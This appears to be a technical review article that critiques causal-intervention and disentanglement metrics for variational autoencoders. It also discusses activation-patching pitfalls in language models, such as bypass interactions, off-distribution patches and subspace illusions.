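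The new scores are on a different scale from those of 2025 because they use absolute instead of squared changes and divide by the number of outputs. Roy and colleagues argue that the calibrated scores allow "unconditionally valid" comparisons between images and tables, because the formula does not depend on how one groups the inputs. But it does depend on the units of the output. If a heart covers 5% of a binary picture, moving it changes at most 10% of the pixels by 1 each, so the average change is at most 0.10. In a table whose columns all have a standard deviation of 1, shifting every column by one standard deviation gives an average change of 1. This difference comes from the data format, so it isn't evidence about the decoder.

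### Feature groups for tables

Tables don't contain shapes that can be moved, as images do, so Roy and colleagues grouped the columns by meaning. In a dataset of incomes, for example, the groups were demographics, education, employment and finances. To change a group, they added 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations to all its columns and recorded how much each latent variable changed.

This takes some inputs off-distribution. The dataset represents a category, such as occupation, by one column per possible value, with a 1 in the right column and 0 in the others. If a fraction is added to every column, the resulting row describes a person who belongs partly to every occupation. To allow a comparison, the team processed the heart pictures in the same way, assigning each pixel to the factor that affected it most. A change to the "horizontal position" group therefore brightens a fixed set of pixels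 without moving the heart. The comparison with tables uses a different input intervention from the one in the 2025 framework.

The responses form a table R with one row per feature group and one column per latent variable. For each latent variable d, dividing the responses by their sum gives shares P_d, and the variable's score is

s_d = 1 − H(P_d) / log G

where G is the number of groups. As in DCI, the score runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a variable that responds to a single group. Feature-Group Disentanglement (FGD) averages these scores with each variable weighted by its total response. The 2026 version of circuit modularity averages them without weights. It has replaced the correlation between neurons entirely, so it avoids the problem with separate sets, but a modularity score from 2026 and one from 2025 measure different things.

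Because modularity does not weight variables by their total response, a nearly inactive variable can raise it a lot. Suppose that a model has two latent variables and the data have four groups. The first variable has a total response of 9, split 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% across the groups, and scores 0.32. The second has a total response of 1, all to a single group, and scores 1. Modularity is the unweighted mean of the two scores, 0.66, while FGD is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.39.

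Roy and colleagues state that FGD equals DCI completeness when each group holds a single independent feature. Under Eastwood and Williams's definitions, however, FGD corresponds to DCI disentanglement in that case, because it scores latent variables rather than factors. The two scores can still differ, because the weights in DCI come from a predictive model and those in FGD come from interventions.

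### Why every whole layer in a chain gets the same score

The team also reported in 2026 that mediation ratios came out close to 1 for every layer, feature group, model and dataset. They correctly traced this to the structure of the encoder, which is a plain chain:

h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), h₃ = f₃(h₂), μ = g(h₃)

Each layer reads only the layer before it. Suppose that an experimenter runs the original input x but replaces the whole second layer with its activations from the altered input x̃. The third layer now receives exactly what it received in the run on x̃, so the result is

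g(f₃(h₂(x̃))) = μ(x̃)

The encoder's output changes by the total effect, so the mediation ratio is 1. The same holds for the first and third layers. If the input is x̃ but the whole second layer is frozen at its original activations, everything after it also stays as it was, so the remaining effect is 0 and the ratio is again 1. These results hold whatever functions the layers compute.

Activation patching has the same limit. Suppose that the latent codes of a donor and a recipient are 4 units apart. Patching any whole layer moves the recipient's code all the way to the donor's, a distance of 4. Roy and colleagues call this distance the compound effect of a layer and try to isolate each layer's own contribution by subtraction:

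direct(l) = compound(l) − compound(l + 1)

with the compound effect set to 0 after the last layer. In a chain this gives:

| Patched layer | Compound effect | "Direct" effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

The subtraction assigns the whole effect to the last layer, whatever the earlier layers contribute. The team calls the method path-specific, but a chain of whole layers has only one path, so the method has no separate paths to distinguish. The team also proves that the direct effects add up exactly to the first compound effect. They do because each middle term is added once and subtracted once, which would happen with any list of numbers. The result therefore also holds in networks with skip connections, where the team expects it to fail.

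Their patching results were almost flat across the three layers, as the derivation requires, except for a slight upward trend in some models trained on the heart pictures. Roy and colleagues suggest that this trend arises because the many input pixels lead to more non-linear compression in each layer, but the compound effect is the same at every layer however non-linear the layers are. The trend must come from something else, such as using different pairs of images for different layers.

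The team proposes skip connections as a remedy, but these help only if the intervention leaves either the route through the block or the route around it unpatched. Suppose a block computes 2h from its input h, and a skip connection adds h to give 3h. When h changes from 0 to 1, the sum changes from 0 to 3. Replacing only the block's output transmits 2 of those 3 units, a ratio of 0.67. Replacing the sum transmits all 3, and the ratio is 1 again, because everything after the block depends only on the sum. In language models, Meng and colleagues could compare layers partly because they restored the state of one token and left the other tokens corrupted.

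In a plain chain, an experimenter can get informative results by patching only part of a layer. The ratios then need not lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a latent variable equals a − b, and an input change raises a by 3 and b by 2. The total effect is 1. Freezing a leaves a change of −2, which has a size of 2, so the ratio is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Freezing b leaves a change of 3, so the ratio is −2.

Roy and colleagues set ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1, which would make both neurons in this example appear irrelevant. They also use the share of ratios outside this range to measure non-linear interaction, reasoning that a linear model would never produce any, but this example is linear and produces two. The measure was zero in all their experiments, which they take to mean that the encoder behaves almost linearly. However, in a chain it would be zero for any encoder, because whole layers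 always have a ratio of exactly 1.

### Do convolutional encoders escape the limit?

The 2025 framework reported different mediation values for different layers. The 2026 paper attributes this to the earlier work's convolutional encoders, where spatial structure supposedly allows "partial non-sequential information flow".

The encoder in the enlarged 2025 paper is a plain chain of convolutional layers with no skip connections, so whole-layer mediation must give 1 there as well. Information can take parallel routes through a convolutional layer. With filters that cover 4 by 4 positions and move two positions at a time, as in the first version of the paper, a neuron in the third layer depends on a window of only 22 by 22 pixels, so information about the left and right edges of a picture travels through different neurons. Replacing the whole layer replaces all of these neurons, just as it does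 in a fully connected layer.

The reported values for shape in a β-VAE were 0.139 for the first layer, 0.120 for the second and 0.001 for the third. These values cannot be the shares of the effect that each whole layer transmits, because everything the latent variables receive has passed through the third layer. If that layer transmitted only 0.1% of the effect, the latent variables would hardly respond to shape.

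The definition can also be read another way. Roy and colleagues replace the activations of one component "while keeping all other activations from the original". If that includes the later layers, a change in the first or second layer does not get past the next layer, and only the last layer can affect the code. The ratios would then be 0, 0 and 1, nearly the reverse of the reported pattern.

The values could instead be averages over single channels. In the first version of the paper, three channels of the first layer had mediation values of about 0.59 to 0.64 each, while the value for the whole layer was between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the model. The layer's value was therefore not the joint effect of its channels, but it could have been their average. Such an average can fall from layer to layer just because the number of channels grows. If the channels' effects add, their signed shares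 sum to 1, and the average is 1 divided by the number of channels. The first version had layers of 32, 64 and 128 channels, which would give averages of 0.031, 0.016 and 0.008. But this average only halves at each layer, so it does not explain a drop from 0.120 to 0.001.

Elsewhere the enlarged version reports mediation scores between 191 and 588. A component in a chain like this cannot transmit 588 times the total effect, so these scores are probably raw distances or sums. The formulas don't show which quantity the code computed for the individual layers.

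Roy and colleagues conclude from the small third value that the first two layers encode most of the information about the factors and the third only refines it, but the values do not support this. The values were also nearly the same for shape, size, rotation and position, differing by less than 0.01. The team infers that the convolutional layers extract features that serve all factors alike, but a score that depended mainly on a layer's size or scale would show the same pattern.

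### Why a continuous sweep suits a discrete code badly

One of the six models in the enlarged study, the VQ-VAE, has a discrete code. Its encoder also produces continuous vectors, but the model then replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned during training. The decoder receives only these entries.

Suppose that the codebook has three entries, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and that the encoder produces (0.3, 0.2) for some part of the heart. The nearest entry is (0, 0). An experimenter then sweeps the first number from −3 to 3. For the first five-sixths of the sweep, up to 2, the nearest entry is still (0, 0) and the picture doesn't change. Beyond 2, the nearest entry is (4, 0), so the picture changes abruptly and then stays the same for the rest of the sweep.

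The resulting CES depends mostly on how far apart the codebook entries are. If the second entry were (40, 0), the sweep would never reach it and CES would be zero, even though switching between the two entries might change the picture completely. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the range from −3 to 3 comes from the normal prior. A VQ-VAE has no such prior to fix the scale of its vectors, so the range is arbitrary. When the vectors have many coordinates, changing a single coordinate is even less likely to change which entry is nearest.

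Specificity also breaks down when almost no pixels change, because the entropy is then close to zero and the score is roughly 1 divided by ε. On the heart pictures, the VQ-VAE's specificity exceeded 200,000, compared with about 0.19 for the continuous models.

CES compares decoded images and uses no gradients, so Roy and colleagues are not quite right to say that it requires continuous gradient information, which the codebook removes. One can compute CES for a VQ-VAE, but a low value may only mean that the sweep never selected a different codebook entry.

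They propose swapping codebook entries directly as future work. The experimenter would replace the entry at one position of the code with another and decode the result. This changes the decoder's input. But codebook entries have no natural order, so there is no equivalent of raising a variable by one unit, and the effect depends on which replacement the experimenter chooses. With 512 entries and a code of 64 positions, a single image allows 64 × 511 = 32,704 different swaps.

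Taking the replacement from the same position in another image would reduce the number and turn the swap into activation patching with a donor. It would also ensure that the model uses the entry at that position. The new entry might still not fit the entries around it, so an experimenter would have to check whether the decoder produces a plausible picture or a visible patch.

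## What the experiments on variational autoencoders found, 2025 to 2026

Roy and colleagues used the framework in two studies, one on images and one mainly on tabular data. For the image study, they trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on five datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 models. Every model had ten latent variables. The six kinds were the standard model, β-VAE with β = 4, β-TC-VAE, DIP-VAE-II, VQ-VAE and FactorVAE. Like β-TC-VAE, FactorVAE penalises statistical dependence between latent variables, but it trains a second network to estimate that dependence.

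The table compares β-VAE with the standard model on Causal Effect Strength (CES) and the DCI disentanglement score. The last column gives the correlation between the two measures across architectures, excluding VQ-VAE.

| Dataset | Images | Factors | Change in CES | Change in DCI | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Hearts, ovals and squares | 5 | −3.21 | +0.205 | −0.95 |
| 3DShapes | Coloured objects in a room | 6 | −4.01 | +0.136 | −0.98 |
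| MPI3D | A robot arm | 7 | −2.10 | −0.151 | Not computed |
| CelebA | Celebrity photographs | 10 | −1.01 | −0.012 | 0.18 |
| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys | 5 | −1.03 | −0.045 | 0.49 |

β-VAE had a lower CES on every dataset but a better DCI on only two. No architecture was best everywhere. β-VAE had the highest DCI on dSprites (0.305), DIP-VAE-II on 3DShapes (0.867), the standard model on CelebA (0.099) and β-TC-VAE on SmallNORB (0.268).

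### A trade-off between effect strength and disentanglement

The team's main claim is that CES falls as a model's disentanglement increases. On dSprites, for example, β-VAE raised DCI from 0.100 to 0.305 while CES fell from 8.23 to 5.02. The team proposes that the stronger KL term suppresses some latent variables, which lowers the average CES, while the remaining variables specialise in single factors.

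The correlations are based on very few data points. For dSprites, the reported p-value of 0.014 is consistent with five architectures. For 3DShapes, the reported correlation of −0.977 and p-value of 0.023 are possible only with four, since five would give a p-value of about 0.004. The published averages reproduce that correlation only if DIP-VAE-II is left out, which the paper does not mention. With DIP-VAE-II included, the correlation is about −0.92 and the p-value about 0.03. The correlation is still strongly negative, but DIP-VAE-II had the best DCI of all the models on 3DShapes and a higher CES than β-VAE (19.5 against 18.8).

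The team tested four datasets but did not correct for multiple comparisons. Under the Holm–Šídák correction, which they used in the tabular study, the smallest of the four p-values would have to be below 0.0127, and the correlations on two of the datasets would no longer be significant. On the other two, CelebA and SmallNORB, the correlations are weakly positive, with p-values of 0.77 and 0.40. These results contradict the team's conclusion that the trade-off holds on all five datasets.

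The first version of the paper, *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported the opposite pattern. FactorVAE scored highest on both disentanglement (0.084) and CES (4.59), followed by the standard model (0.064 and 3.99) and β-VAE (0.051 and 3.43). Three models are too few to establish a positive relationship, but the reversal shows how easily the sign can change when each architecture contributes one point.

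A lower average CES also does not necessarily mean that the model has lost anything. Suppose one model has ten latent variables, each with a CES of 8, and each of five factors is controlled by two of them. Another model might use one variable per factor, each with a CES of 9, and leave the other five inactive. Its average CES is only 4.5, but its decoder can still change all five factors. In one run on dSprites, CES values ranged from 1.1 to 8.4 for β-VAE and from 4.6 to 10.5 for the standard model. This is consistent with the KL term suppressing some variables much more than others, but it does not show that the model needed the suppressed variables.

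### Varying β

Comparing architectures changes several things at once. The team also trained β-VAE on dSprites with five values of β and kept everything else the same:

| β | CES | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.12 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 7.03 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 0.471 |
| 8 | 3.67 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 3.07 | 0.573 |

This sweep is the best evidence for the trade-off. CES falls at every step, and DCI is about six times as high at the end as at the start. The team attributes the dip in DCI at β = 8 to a conflict between removing latent variables and keeping them. A simpler explanation is that the score at β = 4 was high by chance. Each row comes from a single seed, and the sweep happened to use the best of the three β = 4 seeds from the main experiment, whose DCI scores ranged from 0.157 to 0.471. If the table used their average, 0.305, DCI would rise at every step.

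The same spread weakens the comparison with the standard model. The team reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.176 to 0.434 for β-VAE on dSprites, but that range covers only one standard deviation either side of the average, and the lowest result from the three seeds falls outside it. A correct 95% interval for three values with this spread would run from below 0 to above 0.6, which includes the standard model's 0.100.

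In a similar sweep for FactorVAE, the team raised the penalty weight from 10 to 80, but CES stayed between 7.65 and 7.68 and DCI between 0.130 and 0.138. They suspect that the network that estimates dependence among the latent variables stopped giving a useful signal early in training. The controlled evidence for a trade-off therefore covers one method, on one dataset, with one seed per setting. The trade-off may be an effect of a strong KL term rather than of disentanglement in general.

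### Whether β-VAE runs out of latent variables

The team proposes that a capacity bottleneck explains why β-VAE helped on some datasets and did harm on others. Suppressing a few of the ten latent variables does no damage when the data have five or six factors, but when they have seven or ten, too few variables remain and the model has to mix factors.

This explanation fits four of the datasets but not SmallNORB, which still got worse even though it has five factors, as many as dSprites. The team suggests that this is because SmallNORB has fine-grained factors and few images. That may be right, but it is a different explanation, and one could apply it to any dataset where the prediction fails.

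The evidence from MPI3D and CelebA is weaker than it looks. On MPI3D, the DCI calculation gave infinite values for several models because it divides by zero when a latent variable has no importance for any factor. On CelebA, the loss was only 0.012. Its attributes, such as being male and having a beard, are also strongly correlated, which puts any method that favours independent latent variables at a disadvantage, however many variables it has.

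The team also counted active variables, meaning those with a CES above 1. β-VAE had ten on dSprites, 3DShapes and CelebA, eight on MPI3D and seven on SmallNORB. It had at least as many active variables as factors on every dataset. The count shows no suppression on CelebA, where the explanation requires it. β-VAE may still have too few active variables, since a factor such as rotation may need two, but the counts don't demonstrate this.

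The threshold is part of the problem. CES depends on how many pixels change and by how much, so a limit of 1 is lenient on 3DShapes, where the average is about 20, and strict on SmallNORB, where it is about 3. On dSprites, a β-VAE variable with a CES of 1.06 counts as active, although the strongest has 8.40. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) instead calls a latent variable informative if its average KL term exceeds a threshold, a criterion that does not depend on the scale of the pixels. The paper reports KL terms close to zero for some variables on dSprites, which therefore count as suppressed.

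Retraining the models with 20 or 50 latent variables would directly test whether capacity is the problem. If it is, β-VAE should stop doing worse than the standard model on MPI3D. The team lists the fixed number of latent variables, ten, as a limitation and leaves this experiment to future work.

### The collapse on tables

For the tabular study, Roy and colleagues trained the same architectures except VQ-VAE on four tables and on dSprites, again with three seeds and β = 4, for a total of 75 models. They used fully connected networks and the calibrated form of CES, so the values are not comparable with those of the image study.

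| Dataset | CES, standard | CES, β-VAE | Squared error, standard | Squared error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit Default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine Quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On Adult Income, changing any latent variable of β-VAE had almost no effect on the output. The model had evidently stopped using its latent code, a failure known as posterior collapse, in which the posteriors of all latent variables match the prior. Its reconstruction error was 0.951, the same to three decimal places across the three seeds. If every column has a variance of 1, a decoder that ignores the code and always returns the column averages has an error of 1.

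Theory predicts that this can happen abruptly. According to *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022), a variational autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder collapses completely if and only if

ζ_max ≤ √β · η

where ζ_max is the strength of the strongest pattern in the data and η is the amount of noise that the decoder assumes. Suppose that η is 1 and the strongest pattern has a strength of 1.5. With β = 1 the limit is 1, and the model uses its code. With β = 4 the limit is 2, and every latent variable collapses. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) also derives a threshold in β that depends on the strength of the signal. In a non-linear example in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the collapse came only when β exceeded about 22. A value of 4 can therefore be harmless for one dataset and ruinous for another.

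Tables may have a lower threshold because their columns share less variation. Moving a heart in an image changes hundreds of pixels together, so a single latent variable can remove a lot of reconstruction error. A person's occupation and age share much less variation. Roy and colleagues give a similar explanation, as do Lang and colleagues independently. They add that the settings used for images may discard useful information in a table. They propose a penalty of the form β · |KL − C|, which pulls the code towards a chosen amount of information C instead of towards none.

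These experiments didn't test either explanation directly, because Roy and colleagues tried only one value of β. They acknowledge that they would need to test a range of values to tell a gradual decline from a threshold. Their advice to avoid β-VAE on tables with mixed kinds of columns is reasonable for β = 4, but their results don't support extending it to β = 1.5.

The tabular study can also be used to check the trade-off, since the team treats FGD, their disentanglement score for tables, as equivalent to DCI on dSprites. Across the five architectures, the correlation between average CES and average FGD on dSprites is about −0.04, whereas the image study's correlation between CES and DCI on the same dataset was −0.95. β-VAE had the best DCI in the image study but has the second-lowest FGD in the tabular one. The trade-off did not reappear on dSprites, but this is not a clean replication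 because the networks and both measures differ between the studies. Averaged over the four tables, the correlation is about −0.94, but that includes the collapsed β-VAE models, whose latent variables hardly affect the output.

### Effect strength and reconstruction error

Across all 75 models, CES and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886, so each accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the other. A sceptic would conclude that CES is mostly an indirect measure of reconstruction quality.

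Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is the mechanism behind low CES, not a confound. In their account, a strong KL term limits what the code can hold, which leads to poor reconstruction, which in turn leads to low CES. The last step is doubtful because reconstruction error summarizes the decoder's output and does not act on the decoder. CES and reconstruction error both depend on how much the output varies with the code. If the decoder ignores the code, CES is zero and the error is high, but neither causes the other. The low CES on Adult Income is a real property of the model, but the reconstruction error alone would have revealed it.

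CES is useful in practice only if it adds information beyond the error. The paper's best example comes from Credit Default, where three models had errors of about 0.25. FactorVAE had a CES of 0.157, the standard model 0.160 and DIP-VAE-II 0.183. The difference between the first two is negligible. DIP-VAE-II has a higher CES despite a slightly higher error, which goes against the overall correlation, so CES seems to reflect something other than error there.

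Their argument from dSprites is weaker. They write that the architectures have similar errors on this dataset and that CES still separates them in nine of 11 significant comparisons. But those comparisons pool all five datasets, including the tabular ones where the errors differ most. On dSprites alone, the five average errors and CES values have a correlation of about −0.85. They also report that statistically adjusting for the error shrinks the differences between the architectures without changing their order, but they give no figures.

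The pooled comparisons do show that the order is consistent. The team ran 50 tests, comparing ten pairs of architectures on each of five measures. Eleven were significant after correction, nine of them for CES. In seven of those nine, the p-value is so small that all 15 matched pairs of models must have differed in the same direction. Roy and colleagues conclude that CES is the best measure for telling architectures apart, but the five measures did not include reconstruction error, which might have done as well with a fraction of the computation.

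The errors on dSprites are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the binary pixels went into the models unchanged. A uniformly grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5, has a squared error of exactly 0.25 against any binary image, and an all-black picture has a lower error because the shapes are small. The reported errors range from 0.245 to 0.271, so three of the five architectures would do worse than the grey picture. The team more likely rescaled the pixels, as they did the table columns. In that case, the models reconstruct the images fairly well, but the paper's description of the data is wrong.

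### Results that change with the measure

The CES of VQ-VAE was near zero only on dSprites (0.17), although the team reports that it was near zero on every dataset. It was 1.8 on SmallNORB, 2.3 on CelebA and 9.4 on 3DShapes. The SmallNORB value is more than half that of β-TC-VAE, and the 3DShapes value is half that of β-VAE. A near-zero CES might be expected when a continuous sweep is applied to a discrete code, but on some datasets the sweep evidently crosses from one codebook entry to another quite often.

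The two versions of the image study report very different shares of monosemantic latent variables, those that respond to only one factor. In the first version, the share was 27% in the standard model, 44% in β-VAE and 59% in FactorVAE. In the enlarged version, it was 100% for every architecture and dataset. The team explains that the first analysis measured how activations respond to each factor, while the second used CES. But CES as defined has no separate value for each factor, so it is unclear how it could show that a variable responds to only one. The two versions also interpret the polysemanticity score differently. In the first, a score of 1.0 meant that a variable responded to many factors, whereas in the second the team takes scores of about 1.0 as proof that variables are monosemantic. Neither set of percentages is safe to use until someone resolves these discrepancies.

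The β-VAE metric, a standard disentanglement score, also gave odd results. As Lang and colleagues describe it, computing the metric involves holding one factor fixed, varying the others, and training a classifier to identify the fixed factor from the differences between latent codes. On 3DShapes, all six architectures scored between 0.225 and 0.238, while guessing among the six factors would give 0.167. The team concludes that the metric is nearly useless for comparing the architectures. But DIP-VAE-II scored 0.996 on the FactorVAE metric, which uses a simpler classifier for much the same task. If that classifier can identify the fixed factor almost every time, the β-VAE classifier should do much better than chance, so a fault in the evaluation code seems more likely than a fault in the metric.

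According to the abstract of the tabular study, modularity is about 50% lower for tables than for pictures, but the averages are 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for dSprites, a drop of 26%. Roy and colleagues also assigned columns and pixels to groups at random. The random groups had an average modularity of 0.080, compared with 0.099 for the meaningful groups, so most of the score appears even when the groups mean nothing. Without separate random baselines for tables and pictures, it is unclear how much of the difference between them comes from the models.

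The team recommends that practitioners choose models by intervention specificity. Specificity had a correlation of 0.46 with the AUC of a simple classifier on the latent codes, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It also had a correlation of −0.54 with robustness. These correlations pool 75 models from five tabular datasets. Specificity varies more between datasets than between architectures, and some datasets are easier to classify than others, so the correlation with AUC could arise even if specificity made no difference within any one dataset. Someone choosing a model for a particular dataset needs the correlation within that dataset, which the team does not report.

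No independent group seems to have replicated either study. Lang and colleagues come closest, since they also vary one latent variable at a time and record how each output column changes. They found that sweeps centred on each input's posterior identified informative variables better than a fixed range did, which supports the calibration in the tabular study. They did not compute CES or test the trade-off. They also recommend training every model several times and matching the latent variables across runs before averaging, because the variable that tracks a given factor can have a different index in each run. Roy and colleagues say they will release their code and trained models on publication, which would let others recompute the monosemantic shares and the dSprites errors without training any models.

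## What a measured effect leaves undetermined, 2023 to 2026

More seeds and better scores would settle many doubts about the experiments on variational autoencoders, but other questions would stay open even if researchers knew every effect exactly. The component they changed may be only partly responsible for an effect, or the effect may depend on activations that the network never produces by itself. A rival explanation may fit the effect equally well, and the effect may correspond to nothing outside the network. Most work on these problems uses language models or toy networks, but the arguments apply to image generators too.

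### How much of an effect belongs to one component

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so information about the input also reaches later layers by routes around any given component. Vaidvanathan and Arbour call these routes the component's bypass. They derive what patching measures from four runs. With a for the clean input, a′ for the corrupted one and M for the component's activation, the outcomes are:

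- Y(a), from the clean run
- Y(a′), from the corrupted run
- Y(a′, M(a)), from the corrupted run with the component restored
- Y(a, M(a′)), from the clean run with the component corrupted

Restoring the component measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and corrupting it measures what they call the natural indirect effect (NIE):

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
INT = NIE − PIE

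Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the PIE. They follow a later convention that gives the name to the NIE. In the earlier example with A and B, restoring A gave 2 (the PIE) and removing it gave 5 (the NIE), so the interaction, INT, was 3. The PIE keeps the bypass at its corrupted values, so it isolates the effect through the component. The NIE also includes how much a clean bypass amplifies or dampens that effect.

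They also show what makes the interaction large. If δ_M and δ_B are the changes that the switch of input causes in the component's output and in its bypass, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the outcome depends on the two in a straight line.

This matters for image models because the outcome measure can itself be nonlinear. Suppose a pixel's brightness is m + b, where m comes from the component and b from its bypass. Both are 0 in the corrupted run, and in the clean run m is 1 and b is 3. If the outcome is brightness, restoring the component and removing it each have an effect of 1. If the outcome is the squared difference from the corrupted image, restoring it has an effect of 1² = 1 and removing it has an effect of 4² − 3² = 7. The network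 is linear, so the interaction of 6 comes entirely from squaring.

Vaidvanathan and Arbour ranked all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small by both effects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In the task with John and Mary, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was only 0.15.

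Restoring the head with the largest PIE in the names task raised the logit difference by 2.575. Removing it from the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop, because the head contributes much less when the rest of the network has clean input. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by NIE, but only one did by PIE. They have nothing to detect in a corrupted prompt without a repeated name, so restoring them one at a time does little.

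Groups of components interact as well. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name once it is ablated, which no score for a single head could have predicted.

An experimenter can shrink the interaction by choosing more similar prompts, but that also hides components. When the names were merely swapped, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by NIE, though one had ranked second with unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and Arbour therefore recommend reporting interactions rather than trying to eliminate them, since their size and sign indicate when a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components. This is sensible and takes little compute for single components,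 because the four runs are enough, but it does not identify which components interact. Finding those would mean testing 10,296 pairs for 144 heads, and larger groups are too numerous to test.

In a diffusion model, the bypass of one cross-attention layer includes all the other cross-attention layers and the latent image that passes from step to step. Interactions are therefore likely to be at least as common there, although this study did not test any image model. In an encoder that is a plain chain, however, a whole layer has no bypass, so its interaction is exactly zero.

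### Activations that the network never produces

A patch can combine two natural activations into an unnatural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for activations that fill a disc. If the donor lies on the edge at (r, 0) and the recipient at (0, r), copying the first coordinate gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at 1.41r from the centre. The same can happen in a β-VAE that stores rotation as a cosine and a sine, if a patch copies only one of them.

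Their general proof covers every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. In such a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others, the condition Besserve and colleagues call modularity.

Grant and colleagues then examined three methods common in work on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching learned directions. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods. If later layers don't use the unusual part of an activation, it can't affect the output.

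The damage comes from what they call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under the intervention. Their example is a small network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit, and natural inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs changes the answer to A, but it does so by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. The experiment appears to confirm that the network uses this difference to recognise class A, even though the intervention produced the answer through a pathway that the network does not use on natural inputs.

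An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A when an additional input is below 0.75 and class C when it is between 0.75 and 1, even though that input alone would not produce class C. Testing only with values below 0.75 would not reveal this effect.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train directions with a term that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small weight of this term to the usual training objective brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, they compared directions trained only on the usual objective with directions trained only on a modified version of the term. Accuracy was above 99% for both,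 but the distance between patched and natural activations was 0.032 with the usual objective and 0.007 with the modified term, which also gave higher accuracy on classes held out of training. A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless.

Off-distribution activations are easier to notice in image models because they often produce visible defects. But even when the picture looks sensible, as with BigGAN's teddy bear in a tree, the network may not have made it in the usual way.

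### Directions that work through an unused pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction within a layer instead of the whole layer. If v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_recipient + (v · h_donor − v · h_recipient) v

and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which this gives a misleading result. It takes a number x and computes

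h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is 0 for every x. Let x be 5 in the donor run and 1 in the recipient run. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is also 5 (2·2 + 1). This patch works by using the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero, but its effect on the output is the same as that of patching the third unit.

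Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in the task with John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. They applied it inside an MLP that earlier work had found contributes little to the task, and to the state that the whole layer passes on. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone.

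| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the layer's output state |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The disconnected part is the part of the direction that later computation does not read. For the output state, they approximated it as the part that three important attention heads do not read. Inside the MLP, the disconnected part has no effect by itself, but removing it eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the toy network. In the output state, the direction works almost as well without its disconnected part, which is good evidence that the model uses this direction. They even found an effective direction inside an MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

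The result also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little effect. An edit can create a pathway for the new answer even in a layer that never held the original one. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edits are roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits stopped working almost entirely.

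In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives this objection some support. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that one can rotate its three hidden units so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries x, but they answer that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as the model's own variable. Either way, a large effect along a learned direction is weak evidence until it has been compared with other patches.

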